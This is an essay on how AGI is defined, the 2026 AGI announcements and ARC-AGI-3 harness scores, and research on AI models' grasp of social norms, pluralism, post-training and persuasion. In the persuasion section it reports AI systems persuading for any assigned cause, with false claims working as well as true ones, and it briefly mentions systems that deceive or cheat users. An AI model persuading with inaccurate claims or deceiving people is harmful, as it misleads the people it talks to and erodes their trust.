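Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, extend the argument to AGI. Because intelligence is a thick concept, any definition of it includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. AGI is also a technology people hope to build, so defining it also means judging what is worth building. People with different values will therefore tend to define AGI differently, and experiments alone won't resolve their disagreement.

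They support this by listing the choices that existing definitions make. The table gives some of them, with examples from the hall.

| Choice | Some definitions | Other definitions | What it changes at the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which work counts | Work with economic value | Anything people value | Whether help for a club that pays nothing counts |
| Body | Mental tasks only | Physical tasks too | Whether the assistant must be able to set out chairs |
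| Unit | One system | A group or a whole society | Whether to assess the assistant alone or together with the committee |
| Test setting | Working alone | Acting among others | Whether anyone tests how it negotiates |
| Goals | Achieving given goals | Also judging which goals are worth pursuing | Whether it can object to an order to maximise rent |

The last choice concerns what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. Legg and Hutter build it into their formula, and Bostrom assumes it too. *Unsocial Intelligence* objects that people who adopt the thesis prepare the way for machines that pursue their designers' goals and cannot question them, when they could instead aim for machines that help people decide which goals are worthwhile. The objection is not that the thesis is false. Which kind of machine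 is better depends on more than the definition of intelligence. A machine that can question its goals can object to good ones too, and a council might reasonably want to make the final decision itself.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI to give researchers a common language for comparing systems. They rejected a test suggested by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million, because it might create alignment risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this as evidence that even a supposedly neutral definition depends on values. A defender could answer that Morris and colleagues were deciding which tests are prudent to run, not what intelligence is. But those questions are hard to separate when a definition consists of tests.

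This view leaves open whether social navigation belongs in the definition, but people who want to include it or leave it out owe ethical or political reasons. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues favour more attention to social settings, and ask whether testing systems among other agents would lead to fewer harmful surprises after release, which is an empirical question. They also warn in a footnote against settling such questions by definition. If researchers stipulate that an AGI has social skills, they learn nothing about whether skill at science and planning brings social skill with it.

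Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, conclude from the same disagreement that researchers should pursue many specific goals and let more communities help choose them. They think the word "AGI" makes people believe they share a goal when they don't. They also think it encourages "generality debt", which means relying on a system's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. For instance, a company that sells the council a "general" assistant may never have asked whether the assistant can cope with a town in mourning.

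They consider the objection that a better definition would solve these problems, and admit they can't rule this out. They mainly reply that people usually want AGI to be a single goal for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that careful researchers can't remove the hype now attached to the word. This is a reasonable argument about research priorities, but it could be right even if intelligence had a sharp natural boundary, so it adds little to the argument from thick concepts.

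### One intelligence or many?

Realists about intelligence think it has a natural boundary because they take it to be one universal capacity, while pluralists think it consists of different capacities that depend on context. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* illustrates the dispute with desert ants. An ant keeps track of how far it has travelled and in which directions, and uses this to work out the way home. This method suits a featureless desert but would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks work better. Pluralists infer that no single method of navigation is best.

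A realist can reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description human observers impose on the ant. The same argument could be made about the hall. A realist might describe both chess and the Friday dispute as planning when others may interfere, so that one capacity explains success at both. A pluralist would doubt that a score covering both means much, and would separately test how well a system understands norms.

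If realists are right, the argument from thick concepts is much weaker. People valued gold long before chemistry, but chemists could still discover what gold is. Researchers might similarly discover one process behind all intelligent behaviour, and could then check whether social navigation depends on it. So far, the evidence fits both views. When larger models improve at many tasks at once, realists see progress towards a universal capacity, while pluralists see success on tests that humans picked. Even Legg and Hutter's thoroughly realist formula depends on their decision to give simple environments more weight.

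Pluralism also has a problem. If every strategy that works in its own environment is intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word is almost useless for telling them apart. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence* accepts this consequence and suggests that other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others, may be more useful to study. That is probably true for a council deciding whether to install an assistant.

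### Replacing generality with adaptability

Another proposal is to stop asking for generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that human intelligence isn't general. On this view, people are good at what mattered for their survival and don't notice what they are bad at. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write.

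Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had objected to this line of argument, saying that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn, so it doesn't rule out a system that is good at everything people care about.

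They want a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they think existing definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these conditions. They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. The definition covers social tasks, since people can do them, but it does not cover motives.

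Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument. It makes a large difference to who wins a comparison. Suppose system A needs 10 hours to learn to design a protein and 100 hours to learn to manage the hall, while system B needs 40 hours for each. If the hall has weight w and the protein has weight 1 − w, the average learning times are

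A: 10(1 − w) + 100w = 10 + 90w

B: 40(1 − w) + 40w = 40.

A is faster than B if w is below one third and slower if w is above it. With w = 0.1, A averages 19 hours and looks twice as adaptable as B. With w = 0.5, it averages 55 hours and comes second. Measuring the learning times does not determine w.

### Can people measure something objectively if they chose its boundary?

The learning times also suggest an answer to the view that definitions are choices of values. People can choose a concept for a purpose and then measure it objectively. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the usual threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130 for the higher number in a reading. Millions more people then met the definition, though their arteries had not changed. The specialists chose the new threshold to prevent strokes and heart attacks, but a doctor who thinks it is too low still gets the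 same reading from the same patient. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li could accept this, since they also allow a limited form of value neutrality.

Some boundaries also explain more than others. In 1818 a New York jury decided that whale oil was fish oil under a law on inspecting barrels, although naturalists had already classed whales as mammals. The jury's grouping may have served the inspectors, but someone can predict much more about a whale from knowing that it is a mammal than from knowing only that it swims in the sea, including that it breathes air and suckles its young.

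By this standard, facts help determine where to draw the boundary of intelligence, even if they do not settle it. If AI systems that plan and reason better also turn out to understand people better, a single concept covering all these abilities will help researchers predict what a new system can do. Otherwise, it will mislead them. Including good values in the concept looks less promising. In humans, intelligence and psychopathy are almost unrelated, so a concept that included both high intelligence and concern for others would combine traits that predict little about each other. Machines could differ from humans, but someone would have to show that they do.

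The moderate conclusion is that facts rule out some definitions as useless for explanation, and people choose among the rest according to their purposes. This is weaker than the claim that defining intelligence is purely a political act, but it still allows serious disagreement about AGI.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a press briefing but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

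Experts who have thought about AGI for years disagree about the same technology. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. They could probably agree on most of what Astra does, but they differ about whether breadth, efficient learning or originality matters most.

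The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which is how OpenAI designed the model to work.

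The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred harness, 34 points above its best score in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the standard harness was holding its models back. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the standard harness.

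In ARC Prize's view, the score from the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and the other score shows what a model can do with tools its maker designed for it. Both scores are objective measurements, but someone who wants to know whether Astra is an AGI has to decide which conditions count. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

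ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did extremely well on its measure of efficiency, needing fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels in the more favourable setup. But "any skill" literally includes comforting the bereaved and deciding how to divide up a Friday evening. The games test neither, because their rules and goals are fixed and they contain no one who could take offence. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

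### Did anyone test social navigation?

AGI Society compared Astra's results with many proposed tests for general intelligence and found that several proposed dimensions had not been directly evaluated. Some of these tests involve other people. The Turing test requires some understanding of people, although a machine passes it by deceiving a person. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of human jobs a machine can do acceptably. It would cover a good deal of social navigation, because nurses, teachers and managers all deal with people whose values differ.

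Other tests on the list have little to do with social life. In the coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and other tests involve video games or scientific experiments. A comparison of crash rates between Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers comes closest to testing conduct, since safe driving requires consideration for others. None of the tests is mainly about settling conflicts between groups with different values, or about whether a system stays honest when lying would be to its advantage. OpenAI's description of Astra as "our most aligned model" is a claim about its conduct, which scores on puzzles and mathematics do not measure.

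Yet Brockman hopes machines will do more than solve puzzles. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he includes how "we get along better as a society" among the hard questions they might help answer. A definition of AGI that fits this hope would have to include the ability to navigate social life, but the evidence behind the announcements mostly concerned other abilities.

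### What each definition would change

Suppose a parliament requires an independent audit of every AGI before its release, and defines an AGI as a system that can do nearly all human work and acts for people's benefit. A company whose system can do the work but cheats its users could argue that the system is not an AGI and needs no audit. Inspectors would have to find out how the system behaves before they knew whether they had the right to inspect it.

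The same definition could mislead buyers. If "AGI" implied good conduct, the council might take the word as a guarantee and install an assistant whose only demonstrated skill was mathematics. Companies would have a reason to encourage this misunderstanding.

One reason to include benefit in the definition of AGI is that companies are competing to build it first, and a definition can influence what they try to build. In 2025 Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cited press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under such an agreement, a system that earned the money by deceiving customers would qualify, while one that gave away a cure for malaria might not. A definition that mentioned benefit would at least give companies a better goal. But people can make benefit a goal without making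 it part of what "AGI" means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field wants one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the difficulty by basing some duties on what a system can do and others on how people use it, instead of relying on the word. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies many systems by use, so a company cannot escape those duties by denying that its product is an AGI. The practical case for keeping alignment out of the definition is therefore strong, as long as the law separately requires good conduct.

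The practical case for including social ability is better. Widely used tests influence what researchers work on, and a definition without social ability gives developers less reason to test it. They could announce an AGI, correctly by their own definition, before anyone knew how it would treat three groups who want the same hall. Developers still have some incentive to test social skill, since few customers will keep paying for an assistant that offends them. But the assistant can also harm people who aren't customers, such as a youth club that has to live with the decisions of an assistant the council pays for.

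Including social ability carries a risk too. Google DeepMind's list of social skills includes persuasion and deception, and a company that needed high marks in both to claim it had built AGI would have a reason to train for them. Testers could reduce the risk by openly making a choice of values, giving more weight to understanding and cooperation and reporting skill at manipulation separately as a danger.

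Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people affected by AI to help make such choices, for instance through citizens' assemblies. They doubt that publishing experts' reasons is enough, because most people lack the technical knowledge to turn an objection into an alternative definition. They compare this problem to one at the United Nations' climate panel, where developed countries supplied 89% of government reviews of a summary for policymakers. An assembly would include more of the people affected, but its members would still have to settle their disagreements. If only adults could join, the town's teenagers would again have no say.

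## What AI systems grasp of differing norms and values

The case for using one concept to cover both planning and understanding people depends partly on whether AI systems acquire the two together. If systems that improve at mathematics and programming also get better at predicting what members of a choir or youth club will resent, social understanding looks like a product of general learning. If it lags behind, it looks like a distinct ability that developers have to test and train separately.

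Neither result would settle how to define intelligence. Two abilities can improve together because developers work on both, or because researchers test both with written questions, which reward skill with language. A lag in social ability could mean that it is distinct, but it could also arise because training texts leave out gestures and tone of voice, or because a later stage of training suppressed something the system had learned. The results bear only on the claims about understanding and skill, not on the claim about alignment.

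### Predicting what people find appropriate

Some of the best evidence that social understanding comes with general ability concerns everyday manners. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 37 behaviours, such as laughing, crying and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, making 555 scenarios. In a January 2023 survey, 555 Americans (the matching number is a coincidence) each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

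The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were off by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants were further from the averages. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded GPT-4.5's estimates, and the model still came closer than 553 of the participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of the participants after rounding.

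This comparison favours the models, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models predicted an average. Suppose half of a group rates dancing on a bus at 3 and the other half at 7. A model that answers 5, the average, makes no error. Every person is off by 2, although each has reported an opinion accurately and may know exactly what the others think. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be. They suggest that future studies also ask people to predict the average. The result shows that the models know the American consensus very well, but it does not yet show that they know it better than Americans do.

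GPT-5, the newer model, ordered the scenarios slightly more accurately than GPT-4.5, accounting for 91% of the variation, but its estimates were further from the actual averages, by 0.81 points.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

An average rating of 5 could mean the whole town is lukewarm about something, or that half the town loves it and half hates it. An assistant that manages the hall needs to know which. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways an AI system could represent people who disagree.

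Suppose someone asks whether the youth club should be allowed to play music in the hall after nine, and 60% of the town would say yes and 40% no.

- An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers. It would explain why many residents want to allow the music and why many others do not. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
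- A *steerably pluralistic* model can faithfully adopt a perspective that someone specifies. It would say no when asked to answer as the prayer group would, and yes when asked to answer as the youth club would.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 people asked it in separate conversations, it would say yes to about 60 of them and no to about 40.

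Now consider a model that always says yes. It predicts the majority correctly, and it agrees with a randomly chosen resident 60% of the time. The distributionally pluralistic model agrees with a random resident less often, because the chance that both say yes or both say no is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

A test that rewards agreement with individuals therefore prefers the model that ignores 40% of the town. Researchers can avoid this by comparing whole distributions. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. For the model that always says yes, it is

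½ × (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4,

and for the distributionally pluralistic model it is 0. The first model also fails to be Overton pluralistic, and it is not steerable if it still says yes when someone asks for the prayer group's view.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three forms suits every purpose. A model that presents every view may give a fringe opinion as much space as a well-supported one, and somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Steering can produce stereotypes, for example if the model doesn't account for members of the prayer group who enjoy loud music. Matching the distribution is useful for testing a survey before paying for real respondents, but it would be a bad way to run the hall, because the assistant would approve about three in five requests for late music at random.

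The understanding claim requires only that the assistant know the town is split 60 to 40, which it can know without answering in those proportions. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models describe a group's spread of opinion more accurately than they reproduce it when they answer as members of the group.

In an extreme example from *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a biased coin lands heads once in 200 tosses, then asked it to toss the coin. The model gave heads a probability of 68%. Yet for five of the six kinds of distribution in the study, it could correctly name the distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time. Larger models without special training sampled no better, so the ability to sample accurately does not seem to come automatically with size.

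A few hours of training reduced the problem. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward of

A = 2(q − p),

where q is the share that this answer should have and p is its share among the *other* answers in the batch. Suppose the target is 60% yes and the model produces nine yeses and two noes. Each yes has eight yeses among the other ten answers, so it earns 2(0.6 − 0.8) = −0.4. Each no has one other no and earns 2(0.4 − 0.1) = +0.6. The model therefore learns to say no more often. After this training, the probability of heads for the biased coin fell to 4%, still well above the correct 0.5%. The method also improved the match with opinion distributions that the researchers stated in the prompt.

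### How later training narrows the answers

After a language model learns to predict text, developers use example answers and human preferences to make it more helpful and less harmful, a stage called *post-training*. To predict text well, a model has to reflect how often people write different things. Post-training instead rewards it for giving preferred answers, which may make its answers less varied.

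Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence of this in 2024. They compared models' answers before and after post-training with people's answers to surveys in the United States, Japan and Germany, and to a personality questionnaire. They measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance also rose in every other comparison except GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, and the researchers weren't sure that one of the two GPT-3 versions they compared was a post-trained version of the other.

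All of these models are now old, but more recent work still finds narrowing. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how models after post-training increasingly favour a small set of responses, and proposes a training method that rewards variety as well as quality. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how a slight preference can turn into near-unanimity. A common kind of post-training rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

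π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where π₀(y) is its probability before post-training, r(y) is its reward, and β is larger when the penalty for change is weaker. Suppose the model started at 60% yes and 40% no, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If yes earns a reward that is higher by Δ, the odds become 1.5 · exp(βΔ).

| βΔ | Odds of yes to no | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 80% |
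| 3 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 223 to 1 | 99.6% |

Even if "yes" gets a higher reward only because slightly more raters agreed with it, strong enough training will almost eliminate the other view.

A narrow default answer need not be a problem if users can override it. An assistant could normally suggest ending music at nine and still explain the youth club's case when someone asks. Dierking and colleagues therefore tested whether post-training also makes models less steerable. They used questions about six cultural dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, one of which runs from collectivism to individualism. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of the dimension. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one end, then tested them on new questions, including some about work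 and family, topics left out of the training.

The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when told to, and also worse at recognising it. When the researchers described a perspective and asked which of the two actions fitted it, the models increasingly picked the action they had learned to favour. Most failures to take the other side occurred on questions where the models had also failed to recognise it, so refusal explained only a small share of them.

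This suggests that training a system to favour one set of values can damage its grasp of the others. But the knowledge may have become hard to use rather than disappeared. The researchers took versions of Llama 3.1 whose scores for steering and recognition had fallen almost to zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept the default preference. The two tasks were worded similarly, so practice on one may have carried over to the other. A score near zero is also less bad than it sounds, because a question counted only if the model got both sides right, so a model that always picks the same side scores zero.

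The experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas companies train their models on many values at once, so the results show a risk and not the state of any product. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers also think ordinary post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long answers usually mention several perspectives. Developers can also train for variety directly, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several reasonable views.

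Dierking and colleagues propose giving the training process a target distribution as well as a reward, which in theory produces a compromise between the two. If reward alone would lead to odds of 30 to 1 in favour of yes, the target is 1.5 to 1, and both have equal influence, the odds become √(30 × 1.5), or about 6.7 to 1, so the model says yes 87% of the time instead of 97%. In a preliminary test, a practical version of the method moved a model's answers closer to the target. Someone still has to choose the target, and a council that chose a target of 60 to 40 for the town would be making a decision about fairness as well as accuracy.

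### Other countries and other wordings

Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms, and they warn that the same models may do worse with more distant cultures. Sorensen and colleagues reported in 2024 that American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart on the same measure. After post-training, Gemma's answers were about twice as far from either country's as those were from each other, so they matched both countries poorly rather than favoring America.

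Other studies have found a Western bias. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues compared five OpenAI models with national surveys and found that by default all five expressed values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling GPT-4 and the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to local ones in 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

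In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) translated survey questions for a model, but its answers did not necessarily become more like those of people who speak the language. A prayer group that wrote to the assistant in Turkish might therefore get Turkish sentences with American assumptions. The result comes from an older model and may not hold for the latest ones.

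More basically, these surveys may not measure anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that leading models' apparent cultural values varied a great deal with the format of the questions. A model's closeness to a culture on some issues did not predict its closeness on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. Dierking and colleagues had to present every pair of actions in both orders to keep the order from influencing the result. Some of their models could still argue for a view in their own words after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions. People's survey answers vary with wording too, but if swapping two options changes which country a model resembles, a single test gives little evidence of what it would do at the hall.

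### Written tests of social skill

Dealing with people takes more than predicting norms. The *NICE* benchmark (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle different parts of social intelligence. Its 137 questions cover 11 areas, including social perception, relationships, communication and moral judgement. Each question describes a situation and three possible responses, which the model must rank from best to worst. An answer counts as correct only if the whole order matches the experts' ranking, so random guessing would be right about one time in six.

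Five leading models from early 2026 averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.4% for 14 university-educated Chinese adults. The models scored much higher than the people on social responsibility (90% to 73%) and lower on communication (43% to 52%). On sociocultural knowledge, the category most relevant to differing norms, the models scored 67% and the people 71%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

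Qi and colleagues conclude that communication is a relatively independent ability that may not improve reliably as models become more capable. The two models with the best overall scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored worst on communication, while Claude Opus 4.7 came last overall and first in communication. But only 12 questions tested communication, and the gap between GPT-5.5 (36%) and Claude (50%) amounts to fewer than two questions. People also found communication the hardest area, so the models' low scores may simply reflect difficult questions or debatable expert rankings.

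One of the mistakes came on a question about meeting someone for the first time, where one option was to bow at 180 degrees. Ten of the 14 people ranked this worst, but Claude and GPT-5.5 ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5 explained that it expressed politeness. A bow that deep is absurd, and probably impossible for most people. The models seem to have connected bowing with respect without considering what the bow would look like.

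A ranking task also can't show how a model copes when others react to what it does. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by having models play characters who pursue social goals over several turns of conversation. On its hardest scenarios, GPT-4 achieved its goals less well than people did, though several generations of models have appeared since. Qi and colleagues object that such conversations involve many abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed.

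Even systems that can see and hear may miss important signals. Liu and colleagues found that most such systems convert sound and video into text before reasoning about them. If a choir leader sighs and says "Fine, nine o'clock," the transcript may include her agreement but leave out the sigh.

### Persuasion in live conversation

The largest recent test of a social skill with real people, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), examined persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI that argued for it. They did not know which they were chatting with. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The researchers measured each persuader's effect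 against that of a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader proved better than the average AI, even though the debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, and the researchers paid them to prepare. Before the coached round, they could also practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

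The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from the volume of information it provided rather than a finer sense of what each listener cares about. It wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion very well. Matching some of the world's best debaters at human speed is still an impressive social achievement.

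The skill also did not depend on serving the listener's interests. The AI argued for whatever the researchers assigned to it, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. People were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. In the fourth experiment, the AI tried to persuade people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. It raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, and people rated it as more empathetic. Nothing in the result suggests that the AI would have failed to raise money for a bad cause.

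When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

An assistant that could persuade like this would have a powerful tool at the hall, but winning an argument is easier to define than settling a dispute. In the experiments, each persuader had one listener and one position to defend. None had to find a timetable that three groups would accept, or keep the groups' trust after one of them discovered a false claim. The experiments are good evidence for one part of the skill claim but leave the rest largely untested.

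### Do models understand norms or reproduce patterns?

A sceptic can accept all of these scores and still deny that they show understanding. Language models learn which words tend to occur together, and people have written a great deal about job interviews, churches and buses, so a model could predict that crying on a bus is awkward without understanding why.

The models' mistakes give this objection some support. Americans rated reading in church as fairly appropriate (6.4 out of 9), presumably because they had hymns and prayers in mind. GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and Claude and Gemini also predicted too low a rating. All four models underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble at the cinema. Mumbling disturbs a film less than talking does, though it usually sounds like a fault. The models also tended to make the same mistakes (their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60). Strimling and colleagues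 suggest that some social knowledge may require experience that text does not supply.

But shared errors could also come from shared training texts, and some of them disappeared quickly. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, while Claude Sonnet 4 was almost exactly right. If the error came from a limit of learning from text, Claude Sonnet 4 would probably have made it too, since it also learned mostly from text.

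*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* argues that people also rely on patterns in much of their social life. Most people would struggle to explain why laughing is fine at a family dinner and risky at a job interview, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand manners. Whether a system understands norms depends on whether it can predict and explain what people value when the context changes, not on whether it learned this from books or from being embarrassed in public.

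But the norm study tested only prediction. The researchers told the models to write only a number, so the study doesn't show whether the models could explain the norm. Explanations matter because a system can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that in one kind of organisational decision, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their reasoning followed the organisation's own values. Two assistants might both refuse a games night during the mourning, one because the families are grieving and the other because it treats every youth event as a nuisance. Once the mourning ended, only the second would still have its reason to refuse.

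A better test would show whether a system can use the reason behind a norm or has only learned a pattern. Researchers could describe an invented town where mourners play loud music all night to keep the dead company, then ask what would offend them. A system that had only learned to associate mourning with quiet would cancel the games night, while one that could use the description would identify a silent hall as more likely to offend. Dierking and colleagues included a simple version of this test in their experiments. Before the one-sided training, their models could usually follow either of two opposed principles when the prompt stated it. At the hall, however, the assistant would often have to infer the principle from evidence such as a few angry phone calls and a rehearsal that nobody attended.

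## Whether conflicts of value have answers that intelligence could find

Even if an assistant could predict exactly what everyone in the choir, the prayer group and the youth club wants, it would still have to decide which group gets Friday. Anyone who claims that a more intelligent assistant would decide better needs a standard for what counts as better.

Some group decisions have a correct answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose among candidates for a university job. Each person saw only some of the ratings, and the correct choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ones. Groups working alone agreed on the correct candidate 32.6% of the time. Other groups had help from a language model, which summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. They agreed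 on the correct candidate 56.5% of the time, although the model wasn't given the answer.

The researchers could mark this task because they had decided beforehand what made a candidate best, and nobody has set such a standard for the hall. If conflicts of value have right answers anyway, and intelligence leads to them, the alignment claim becomes much stronger, because a sufficiently intelligent system would at least know how to treat all three groups well.

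### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought many such conflicts have no ideal solution. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that genuine goods such as liberty and equality can collide, so having more of one means giving up some of the other. He thought a society that fully realises every good would be a contradiction, not just hard to achieve.

Later philosophers tried to say more exactly how two goods can resist comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's example is a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But a small pay rise for the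 lawyer doesn't seem to make the legal career better, so the two were not equally good to begin with.

Some philosophers reply that one career is better and we just can't tell which. Others say that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that the two careers are a borderline case. Ruth Chang argues that they are comparable, but by a fourth relation that she calls being *on a par*. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. It would be odd if one of these small steps made an incomparable pair comparable, so she concludes that Mozart must be comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo.

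What intelligence could achieve depends on which of these replies is correct. If the difficulty is ignorance, a better reasoner might discover which option is better. If the options are on a par, or the case is borderline, there is no ranking to discover, and a perfect reasoner would say so.

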